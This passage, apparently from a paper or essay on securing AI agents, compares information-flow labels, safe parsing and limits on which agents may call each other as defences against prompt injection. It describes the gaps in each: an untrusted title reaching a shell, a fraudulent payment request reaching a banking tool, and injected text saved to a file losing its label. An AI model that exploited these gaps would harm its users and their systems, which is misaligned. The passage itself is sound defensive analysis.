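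| Logins and isolation for local services | No effect | No effect | Stops callers who lack access | Setup and maintenance |

Labels and parsing solve different problems, even when they protect the same action. Suppose a phone agent has information-flow control, and its user asks it to copy a film title from a web page into a search box. The title is untrusted, but a sensible policy lets the agent type it because the user asked for it. If the orchestrator then passes the title to a shell, the shell will still read an ampersand in it as part of a command. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that developers have built every tool correctly, which wasn't true of the vulnerable phone agents or Semantic Kernel's hotel search.

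Safe parsing has the opposite limit, because it would deliver a fraudulent payment request to the banking tool as exactly as it would deliver the title to the search box. Limiting which agents may call each other could keep that request away from an agent that handles payments, but not if the task requires both that agent and the one that read the request.

Even a well-matched set of defences can miss untrusted content that has been saved to a file. FIDES keeps its labels in the planner's memory, so if a coding agent saves a stranger's text as a project setting, an editor or Git can later open the file without any label attached. Information-flow control could protect the host in that case only if the orchestrator blocked the write, or if the label stayed with the file and the program that opened it checked the label.
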